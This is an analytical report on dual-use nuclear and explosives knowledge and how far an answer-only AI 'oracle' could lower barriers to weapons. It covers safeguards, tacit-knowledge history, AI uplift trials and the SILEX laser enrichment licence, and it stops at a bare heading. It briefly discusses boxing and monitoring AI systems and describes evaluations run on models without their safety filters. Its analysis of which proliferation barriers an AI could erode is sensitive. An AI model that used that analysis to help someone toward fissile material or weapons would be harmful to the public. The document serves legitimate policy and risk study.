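# Dual-use overlap in energy, materials and nuclear technology

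## How nuclear and explosive capability is held back, and what an oracle could change

Dual-use knowledge or equipment serves both civilian and weapons purposes. This is the norm in nuclear engineering, where a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. The overlap is weaker elsewhere in the physical sciences. Quarries and armies both use high explosives, and fusion experiments share some physics with warheads. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, acknowledged the problem in its 1968 rules, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The IAEA wrote that peaceful nuclear technology "is closely coupled with that for the production of materials for nuclear weapons".

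Since 1945, governments have handled the overlap mainly by controlling materials and machines, and only partly by keeping secrets. A very capable AI system that only answered questions would change what people know, but it wouldn't give them the materials or machines. How much closer that knowledge would bring anyone to a weapon depends on what was holding them back.

### Oracles and information hazards

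An oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action in the world. The definition comes from *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a paper on methods of controlling such a system, which concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a related system called "Scientist AI". It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions and attaches a probability to each answer. They hope it would speed up human science, vet the actions that other AI systems propose, and help with AI research.

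Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about an AI agent that pursues its own goals and escapes human control. Removing the system's ability to act partly addresses that worry, but it does much less about a person who reads a correct answer and acts on it. They suggest that a second copy of the system could screen predictions and withhold harmful ones, such as a forecast that would sway an election. A question about separating isotopes is harder to screen, because the same answer may interest both a fuel company and a weapons ministry.

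*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the standard term for this kind of danger. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, an oracle becomes more hazardous as its answers to dangerous questions become more accurate.

Bostrom lists several forms of information hazard, three of which apply closely to an oracle. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea of a fission bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and even a demonstration that something is possible raises the chance that others will succeed in copying it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent option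 that is already public, which helps an adversary narrow a vast search. An oracle that refused to give any design details but ranked lines of research by promise would avoid the data hazard but could still create the other two.

In 2026, AI systems summarize existing knowledge and also produce new results in mathematics and mathematical physics. An oracle that could answer open questions in the physical sciences was mostly a philosopher's thought experiment a decade earlier, but these results make it something to plan for.

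### Why fissile material is the chokepoint

Reactors and nuclear weapons both get their energy from fission, in which neutrons split heavy atomic nuclei. Only certain kinds of uranium and plutonium, called fissile material, can sustain the explosive form of the chain reaction. Anyone who wants a weapon has to produce this material or steal it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains. Production needs large, specialised plants. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* both describe production as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

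The uranium route requires enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and more than 99 percent uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so most plants separate them by their slight difference in mass, which is slow and repetitive work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) gives the usual ranges. Nearly all commercial reactor fuel is between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235. High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which most advanced reactor designs require, is above 5 percent and below 20 percent. Uranium above 20 percent counts as highly enriched and is used mainly in naval reactors, weapons and some research reactors.

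Engineers measure the effort needed to separate uranium isotopes in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure according to Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021). A plant's capacity in SWU is the same whether it supplies an electricity company or a bomb programme. Enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel takes a lot of time and resources, but going from there to weapons levels is relatively quick, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How do countries create nuclear weapons*. That is why analysts worry about breakout, a state's open or sudden turn from a civilian programme to making weapons material. Wood and colleagues add that a centrifuge plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could supply an arsenal, and that any state with a reactor, or plans for one, has a plausible civilian reason to want such a plant.

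Plutonium forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs. At first it stays locked in spent fuel so radioactive that thieves could hardly handle it. Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, removes that protection. Its civilian purpose is to recycle the material as new fuel, but according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a country that wanted plutonium for weapons would use the same process. Of the 31 countries with active nuclear power programmes, five (China, France, India, Japan and Russia) have chosen plutonium fuel. The report's committee took the restraint of the other 26 as evidence that no country needs such fuel.

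Opinions on that differ. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) sees merit in exploring recycling soon, provided that governments and industry first study the open questions and arrange to contain the risks. Existing plutonium stocks are already large. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues report that the world has separated more plutonium for civilian purposes than for weapons, and that all of it is usable in weapons.

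### Six barriers, and two kinds of actor

Fissile material is the hardest requirement to meet, but there are many others. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a nation needs to build a nuclear weapon: fissile material, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions able to run a large construction project, and somewhere to build and test. These requirements, together with the risk of being caught, can be grouped into six barriers. States and small groups face each barrier differently.

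| Barrier | For a state | For a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Can build the plants over years, often with a civilian reason | Cannot build the plants; has to steal or buy |
| Design knowledge | Can set its own scientists to work on it | Depends on open sources and on anyone it can recruit |
| Skill | Can train people and learn from failures | Has few people and few attempts |
| Equipment | Can import under a civilian programme or manufacture at home | Attracts notice when it shops for unusual items |
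| Organisation | Has ministries, budgets and secure sites | Becomes easier to infiltrate as it grows |
| Detection | Faces inspectors, satellites and foreign intelligence, then political pressure or attack | Faces police and intelligence services, then arrest |

Skill includes tacit knowledge, which passes between people by practice and which nobody fully writes down.

Most of these barriers only delay a state with money and patience. Only detection can stop it outright, if other governments notice early enough and care enough to respond. The National Academies committee judged that no non-state actor could build and run plants to make fissile material, but that a group that obtained highly enriched uranium might be able to master the science of a crude device. Preventing nuclear terrorism therefore depends heavily on locks, guards and the removal of surplus stock. By the committee's count,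 32 countries and Taiwan had cleared out all their weapons-usable material, but 22 countries still held some, and about 85 civilian facilities still ran on highly enriched uranium, 56 of them in Russia.

An oracle could directly lower the design-knowledge barrier, and it might ease the equipment barrier by suggesting substitutes. It cannot supply plutonium or the organisation that a weapons programme requires. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the military consequences of AI depend on organisations rather than on the abilities of any one model.

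Still, some answers could indirectly weaken the material barrier while looking like energy research. The gas centrifuge is the precedent. It became the most economical way to make reactor fuel, but Wood and colleagues also consider it particularly well suited to acquiring a first weapon. It uses far less electricity than the older gaseous-diffusion plants and is harder to detect from outside. The technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A cheaper or smaller method of enrichment would repeat that pattern, whether a person or an oracle devised it.

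### The control system in outline

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear-armed members will work towards disarmament. Article IV affirms the right to peaceful technology without mentioning enrichment or reprocessing, but Ferguson notes in *Proliferation Risks of Nuclear Power Programs* that governments have usually read it as including both. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

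Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Four of them had not yet concluded the required agreement as of May 2023, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty, though the Arms Control Association notes that all five let the agency inspect selected civilian sites. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The European Union (2026) told the agency's board that without this protocol, inspectors can verify the material a state has declared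 but cannot credibly assure anyone that it has hidden nothing else.

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These safeguards deter states from diverting nuclear material, but do not physically prevent it. A state that diverts material has to expect discovery in time for others to react.

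That logic fails where inspectors cannot go. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported in June that the agency had been unable to inspect Iranian facilities affected by the war of June 2025. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack. The treaty is also under strain. Perry World House records that its 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document.

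Export controls are national licensing rules for selling or sharing listed goods, software and knowledge abroad. Major suppliers coordinate their lists through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they founded after India's nuclear test of 1974. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to have such controls and to make private trafficking a crime. The resolution followed the exposure of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose black-market network sold centrifuge parts and blueprints. Ferguson takes that affair as proof of how weak many governments' controls were. Exporting governments also have mixed motives. In *Nuclear Energy*, a report for the US Congress, Holt (2026) writes that the United States has long aimed to sell civilian nuclear technology while keeping it out of foreign weapons programmes, and that recent plans for reactors in the Middle East have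 revived doubts about whether international controls can prevent such diversion.

Governments keep the remaining knowledge secret by classifying it. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing weapons information even with Britain, its wartime partner in developing the bomb. US law still treats information on weapon design and fissile material production as secret because of its subject until the government releases it, though lawyers dispute how far this covers private research. Secrecy rules apply to documents and the people cleared to read them. An oracle reasoning from published physics might arrive at a classified fact without seeing a classified document, and its operators, who also lack clearance, might not recognise the fact as classified.

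### Conventional explosives

Ordinary explosives are energetic materials, which store chemical energy and can release it very fast. The material barrier to making them is low. Mining, demolition and construction use explosives in bulk, and many of the ingredients have everyday uses in farming and industry. Turning the raw material into a weapon does not require a plant comparable to an enrichment facility.

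Control therefore depends on restricting precursors (the ingredient chemicals), licensing and policing. A 2019 European Union regulation restricts which precursors the public may buy and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. In the United States, buyers of commercial explosives need a federal licence or permit. Police and intelligence services have to catch anyone who gets past these checks.

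Material for explosives is much easier to find than material for nuclear weapons, so a lack of knowledge and skill is a larger part of what holds attackers back. A detailed answer about explosives could therefore help a lone attacker more than any answer about nuclear weapons, although the worst outcome is far smaller. Armies would gain less from the same answer, since they already have effective explosives and the factories to make them, but they might be interested in a new substance with markedly better performance.

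### Questions to put to each advance

Labelling a whole field dual-use settles little, because almost all of nuclear engineering would qualify and so would much of chemistry. Four narrower questions do more to separate one advance from another:

- Which barrier falls? A better reactor simulation and a cheaper enrichment method both count as nuclear research, but only the enrichment method brings fissile material closer.
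- For whom does it fall? A technique that needs a national laboratory is no use to a small group, and a technique that nuclear-armed states mastered decades ago may still be valuable to a state without weapons.
- What control remains? If inspectors still have material to count, or customs officers a rare machine to look for, an answer does less damage than it would where secrecy was the only protection.
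- Could people get the civilian benefit in another form? A power company wants cheap electricity and a hospital wants isotopes, and sometimes an oracle could serve them with a finished result, a different technology or a less detailed answer.

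## Design knowledge and skill: the Nth Country Experiment and the uninvention argument

An oracle supplies only words, so its value to a weapons programme depends on how much of the work people can learn from words. For nuclear weapons, researchers have reached two conclusions that seem to conflict. In the 1960s a US laboratory found that a few young physicists could design a nuclear weapon from published literature. Thirty years later two sociologists argued that making such weapons takes so much unwritten skill that the world could, in a qualified sense, forget how to do it.

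### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon, in 1960, US analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", their term for any further state that might follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In spring 1964 Livermore, one of the two main US weapons design laboratories, set out to see whether a few capable physicists with no background in weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Government reviewers removed most of the substance from the records published by the National Security Archive (2025), but the outline of the experiment remains.

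Livermore began the experiment with two men who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year for a regular post at the laboratory. They could read anything in the open literature and use unclassified computing and technical support. Because any design they produced would be secret by law, Livermore gave them security clearances but told them to avoid all classified material. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the members' facial expressions might have revealed that they were on the right track. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and anonymous weapons designers calculated the result and sent it back.

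Livermore had planned for the work to take one year, but it took three years part-time, or about three person-years. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing the CIA, the State Department and other agencies before anyone told them whether their design was good. After their last briefing, James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

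Nautilus goes a little too far in concluding that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three also had Livermore's computers, and the hidden designers gave them reliable results for tests they didn't have to run, an advantage no real Nth country would have had.

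They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could draw on two decades of published work in neighbouring fields, advantages that the wartime pioneers lacked and any later programme would share. The US government still withholds their bibliography, even though every publication in it is unclassified. The reviewers evidently regard the list itself as an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense. A capable oracle AI could probably compile a similar list in minutes.

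The experiment ended with a design on paper. The final report reportedly held enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, but no shop tried, so nobody learned how many attempts a working device would have taken. The physicists also assumed a supply of fissile material, and an appendix on costs listed its production as the main expense. Frank warned the officials he briefed against the popular belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He said most technical people would find it much harder than that to transfer the understanding.

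### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Frank's remark anticipates the longer argument by MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They contrast tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, with explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. They suggest that some tacit knowledge may be impossible to put into words.

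The uninvention argument starts from the claim that designing and making nuclear weapons requires both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge that exists in many copies will survive anything short of social collapse, but tacit knowledge lasts only as long as the people who have it and those they train. If nobody designed or built a weapon for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last skilled people would die without successors. Later engineers might still have the drawings, but to copy the old weapon they would have to rediscover the missing skills, and there is no reason to expect that to be easier than acquiring them was the first time.

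The fuller version, a chapter by MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Knowing Machines*, takes its first evidence from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the job would be easy once the fissile material was ready. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of the work was practical engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

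The second body of evidence came from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the US weapons laboratories, which kept to unclassified matters. Designers told them that a newcomer with a good physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from fifty to seventy. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Production also depended on designers' judgement. For each weapon system, factories sent Livermore 150 to 200 reports a month on parts with nicks or scratches, and designers had to decide whether each flaw mattered.

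The third body of evidence is the record of later programmes. If a good description were enough, countries that had one should have moved much faster than the United States did. MacKenzie gives these approximate dates:

| Programme | Start | First test | What it had from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description of the first American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
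| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they compiled from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | A few veterans of wartime work on fissile material, but no weapon designers |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and plant designs, but little about the weapon itself |

The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, recalled that his staff still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The British ended up with a different design, partly because they judged the original unsafe to carry fully assembled in an aircraft. US officials have said that Pakistan later received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies in the 1980s, but a shortage of skilled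 people held back its enrichment work and weapon design.

### Weak points and replies

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in their case. Every foreign programme on their list seems to have succeeded with its first test, which is a problem for a theory that stresses local skill. Nearly all these programmes also had to produce their own fissile material, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a reason to stress that judgement needs tests, although the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. Spinardi (1998) generalises this in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, arguing that people disagree about which skills matter according to their interests.

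Mackenzie and Spinardi also give three reasons not to overstate the argument. Knowing that a bomb is possible encourages later teams and shows them where to concentrate. Engineers can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. Every well-documented programme eventually aimed for a sophisticated arsenal, so the record is weak evidence about a group that would settle for one crude device. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that nothing in their research ruled out someone building a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts.

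With these concessions, the argument fits the Nth Country Experiment fairly well. The Livermore physicists showed that talented people could finish a design on paper in a few years. The historical programmes had most of their trouble afterwards, in workshops and at test ranges. A state would face both stages, but the experiment tested only the design stage.

Dennis, writing for intelligence analysts in 2013, accepts the evidence but draws a more modest conclusion. A lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it rarely stops one, so he calls it a "show slower". The delay is still valuable because it gives other governments time to notice and respond, though they can also misjudge the programme. Dennis thinks foreign agencies misread Iraq's programme before 1991 partly because they did not know how skilled the Iraqis were and assumed Iraq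 would not repeat the laborious methods of the 1940s.

Dennis also points out that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. This is a problem for the uninvention argument because a future programme could buy equipment that replaces some of the skills an earlier one had to develop. MacKenzie accepts that bought equipment makes the task easier, but cites Iraq as evidence that buyers still need skilled people to use it.

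States without the skill have usually acquired it by sending their own people abroad. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their services to aspiring nuclear states, but Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, reports that the exodus never came. Successful programmes almost never relied on foreign recruits for important work. They sent young scientists to foreign laboratories, often under civilian energy programmes, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, a US national laboratory. Iran may be an exception, since Dennis thinks it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

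Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes uninvention as a practical goal and broadens it to cover the whole weapons complex, which he treats as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs that governments must maintain. If only the skills fade, a government can still revive them. He thinks skills began to fade in the United States in the 1990s, when experienced designers left and nuclear careers lost their appeal, until the government stepped in. Ritchie concedes that a state determined to rearm, whatever it takes, could probably succeed, so disarmament can be more or less difficult to reverse but is never certain to last.

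### What a patient expert adviser could put into words

None of these writers had a superintelligent adviser in mind. Knowing why a piece of knowledge is unwritten helps in judging what such an adviser would change. The sociologist Harry Collins, whose account Ritchie recommends, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational knowledge could be put into words, but the people who have it keep it secret or do not realise that others lack it. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as a machinist's touch. Collective knowledge comes from belonging to a group with shared habits and standards.

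An oracle could supply much of the relational kind. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers, who had plenty of written information about centrifuges, lost a number of machines before they traced the failures to an ordinary workshop habit. The lesson can be stated in one sentence, but their documents did not include it. An oracle that could read their records and ask follow-up questions might have helped them find the cause much sooner. The designer's abandoned textbook is also weaker evidence against an oracle than it first appears, because a book has to anticipate every case, while an oracle can respond to the one at hand.

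The answers would still depend on what people could observe and report, because reasoning alone cannot reveal the state of a part that nobody has examined. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that some quantities in their computer models could not be derived from theory and had to come from tests. A superintelligent system might derive more of these quantities than designers could in the 1990s, but checking its results would still require measurements.

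Bodily skill is harder for an oracle to supply. An oracle can describe a good result and explain why the last attempt failed, but the person at the bench still has to practise. Better machines can replace some of that practice, but then the problem is again access to equipment, which export controls can restrict.

An oracle could replace only part of a weapons laboratory's collective knowledge. Laboratories rely on senior designers to find the faults in junior colleagues' proposals, and an oracle could do much of that reviewing. It could not, however, recruit a few hundred people and get them to work to the same standard.

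### What the trials of AI assistance found

The best measurements of AI help with hands-on work come from biology. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 an OpenAI model had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The largest trial of whether beginners could turn such answers into laboratory results, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five practical tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

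The AI made no significant difference to how many people finished the core workflow. About four people (5.2 percent) finished with AI and about five (6.6 percent) without it, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, though the overall trend was not statistically significant.

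Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same work. The trial therefore partly measured the quality of mid-2025 advice, which weakens what at first looked like good evidence for a barrier of tacit knowledge. A superintelligent oracle would presumably not make those mistakes. We won't know how much of the barrier would remain with correct advice until someone repeats the trial with better models.

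The benefit of AI help is much clearer in desk work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices working on computer-based problems raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent with AI. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 673 German IT apprentices, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on the tasks that were beyond their training.

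Help from an AI model may last only as long as the user has access to it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had 573 consultants attempt data science problems outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it but lower than expert data scientists, and they showed no sign afterwards of having learned the material. If this holds for technical work generally, an operator who cuts off a suspicious user also takes away much of the help, except for any answers the user has saved.

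These findings apply only partly to nuclear work. The desk studies resemble the paper stage of the Nth Country Experiment, and they suggest that an oracle would shorten it. The laboratory trial is less comparable because its participants had suitable equipment and could make mistakes and try again, while a group with stolen fissile material might have enough for only one attempt. Good advice would matter more to such a group, but its members would also have less chance to practise.

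The trial also tested beginners, whereas a state would employ trained engineers who already have the manual skill but lack particular pieces of know-how. They could probably get more from an oracle than beginners could, though none of these studies measured that. This help would mainly shorten the delay that Dennis wants governments to use. Governments might also get less warning because, as Carrigan observes, people who already know the craft need fewer experiments and less spare material, which makes a secret programme easier to hide.

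## Laser uranium enrichment: SILEX from petition to licence

Laser enrichment may turn out to be better than existing ways of enriching uranium, which would make weapons material easier to obtain for every state that learned it. The Australian company Silex Systems developed the leading version, SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). On 30 November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, approved the first commercial plant to use it. Sixteen years earlier, physicists had asked the NRC to require companies to study how such plants might aid weapons programmes, but the agency refused.

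SILEX uses laser light that affects uranium-235 slightly more than uranium-238. Equipment can use that difference to draw off uranium slightly richer in uranium-235, and repeated passes enrich it further. The physics is well understood, but the developers keep the engineering details secret, according to *SILEX*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### The petition and the unused licence

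The US government assessed SILEX once, in 1999, before the technology moved from Australia to the United States. The law requires a proliferation assessment for nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries, but not when a company later applies to build a plant on US soil, as the NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) explains.

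In November 2010 the American Physical Society (APS), a large association of physicists, petitioned the NRC to make every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing plant assess the proliferation risks of building and running it. The society wanted applicants to address questions such as whether someone could easily alter the design to divert nuclear material, whether a state could build and run such a plant undetected, and whether the plant needs unusual components whose purchase would expose the buyer. It complained that the NRC's reviews dealt with such matters in separate parts of an application and that nobody considered them together.

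Francis Slakey, who filed the petition for the society, also doubted that the technology would do the public much good. He and Linda Cohen examined the claim that it would lower electricity bills in an article, and concluded that the savings would not outweigh the proliferation risk. Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012) reported that Slakey later told a congressional briefing that a consumer would save at most $1.85 a month, even if SILEX captured the whole US fuel market.

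At that time GE Hitachi was the main owner of Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), the company that holds the exclusive licence to use SILEX for uranium. GE Hitachi had commissioned an outside review, which concluded that a commercial laser plant would pose no greater risk than a centrifuge plant and that the technology was well beyond the reach of countries seeking nuclear weapons. It did not publish the review because it contained proprietary information. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said that the review was seven pages long and that three of those were biographies of the reviewers, which would leave only four for evidence.

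Acton objected to commercialising the technology before anyone had properly analysed its risks and benefits, but he did not oppose the technology itself. In The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, he said that such an analysis might well find that the benefits outweighed the risks.

On 25 September 2012, with the petition still pending, the NRC licensed GLE to build a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. GLE never built it. The company blamed poor market conditions, according to World Nuclear News' *GLE submits full application for laser enrichment facility licence*. The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* records that GLE gave up the licence in January 2021, as GE Hitachi transferred the company to Silex (which now owns 51 percent) and the Canadian uranium company Cameco (49 percent).

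### Why the regulator said no

The NRC published its refusal in June 2013 and gave two main reasons. It said that a company has no access to secret intelligence about other countries' nuclear ambitions, so its assessment would give the regulator little information. It also held that its existing rules already dealt with the risks at each plant through guards, material accounting, security clearances, protection of classified information and export licensing. The NRC added that wider policy on the spread of nuclear weapons belonged to the President, Congress and departments such as State and Energy.

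The point about companies is fair, but it supports having the government do the study, which is roughly what Acton wanted. The NRC replied that other agencies routinely assess sensitive technologies, but the only government assessment of SILEX it cited was from 1999, and Acton said that nobody in the US government was doing a thorough analysis. A method developed entirely within the United States would not need even an assessment like that one, and for such methods the NRC relied on the secrecy rules.

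The existing rules on guards and accounting protect a US plant from thieves and dishonest staff, but they have no effect on a foreign government that sees the plant succeed and decides to develop its own, which was the danger that worried APS most. APS had warned that commercial success might itself attract such governments, and one member of the public commented that they would care whether the method worked, not whether it made money. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. The NRC answered that when it decides on a licence, it does not consider whether the licence would show the world that a technology is feasible.

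Of the 2,389 people and groups who commented on the petition, most sent identical form emails in support. Among the separately written letters, 50 supported it and two opposed it. APS (2013) called the decision unfortunate and urged companies developing nuclear fuel technologies to commission independent assessments voluntarily.

### The demonstration and the Paducah licence

GLE kept a test facility running in Wilmington through the change of owners. In September 2025 it announced that it had completed a large-scale demonstration, and in October an independent reviewer confirmed the result. According to Silex's *Full Year Operational Update* (2026), the process had reached level 6 on the US Department of Energy's technology readiness scale, meaning it had worked in a pilot plant.

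By then GLE had applied to build at Paducah, Kentucky, beside a gaseous-diffusion plant that closed in 2013. The Department of Energy stores depleted uranium there from decades of enrichment. This material still contains some uranium-235, though too little for centrifuges to recover at a profit. GLE has a contract for more than 200,000 tonnes of it, enough for about 30 years.

The NRC reviewed the application in 16 months, about half the time its past reviews of enrichment plants took. Under the position the NRC took in 2013, GLE did not have to include a proliferation assessment. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the licence allows up to 6 million SWU of enrichment a year and a uranium-235 content of up to 8 percent, which is somewhat above today's reactor fuel and far below weapons levels. In a notice about the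 plant's environmental effects, the NRC (2026) described an operating life of up to 40 years.

The plant's full capacity would equal 47 percent of the 12.7 million SWU that US reactor operators bought in 2025. Russia supplied 26 percent of that year's purchases and US producers 23 percent. Mercer (2026) calculates in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* that the plant could raise the domestic share to about 70 percent if demand and other supplies stayed the same.

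That calculation is generous, because it assumes all of the plant's capacity would replace enrichment that US operators now buy. GLE plans at first to enrich the depleted uranium only to the level of natural uranium. The product would replace newly mined uranium and, according to Silex, supply about a tenth of what US reactors need. Another plant would still have to enrich it before most reactors could use it. GLE would add capacity for reactor fuel later. Silex also hopes to make HALEU for advanced reactors, which the current licence does not allow.

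Before the plant can produce anything, GLE has to demonstrate full-scale equipment and complete a feasibility study, and its owners have to make a final investment decision on a project that Mercer estimates will cost $1.76 billion. GLE plans to start construction in 2027 and commercial production by 2030. US waivers for Russian uranium end on 1 January 2028, so even on schedule the plant would open two years too late to replace those imports when they stop.

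### Why small plants are hard to find

Governments look for secret enrichment plants by studying satellite images for large or unusual buildings, watching for heavy electricity use, tracking purchases of specialised parts, and taking samples that might contain traces of uranium. The inspection system developed around centrifuges, and laser enrichment could make several of these methods less effective.

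A more efficient process needs less floor space for the same output. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites an estimate that a laser plant able to enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year could be smaller than a basketball court. Such a plant would fit in an ordinary warehouse. If it also used less electricity, its power consumption would be less likely to attract attention.

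A process that needs fewer stages could also let a state produce weapons-grade uranium sooner after deciding to make it. This shorter breakout time would give other governments less time to react, even if inspectors visited the plant regularly.

Export officials also have more trouble spotting suspicious orders for laser enrichment than for centrifuges. Centrifuges need special materials that exporting countries control tightly, while lasers and precision optics have many legitimate buyers in research, manufacturing and medicine.

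The most detailed public support for this argument is Snyder's *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (2016). Snyder modelled a laser process that may resemble SILEX, designed a hypothetical plant that could use it to produce enough uranium for at least one weapon a year, and estimated the space, energy and technical skill it would need. He concluded that the plant might need less of all three than a comparable centrifuge plant.

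Snyder worked without GLE's design data, so he could not check whether his model matched the real process. The real technology could be less worrying than he estimated if the model missed losses and breakdowns that decide whether a plant runs well, but it could equally perform better than his model. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Proliferation assessment of third generation laser uranium enrichment technology*, Snyder presented the results as preliminary and as a reason for a formal public assessment using the actual design information. CSIS was still calling for such an assessment after the 2025 demonstration.

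### Reasons to doubt the alarm

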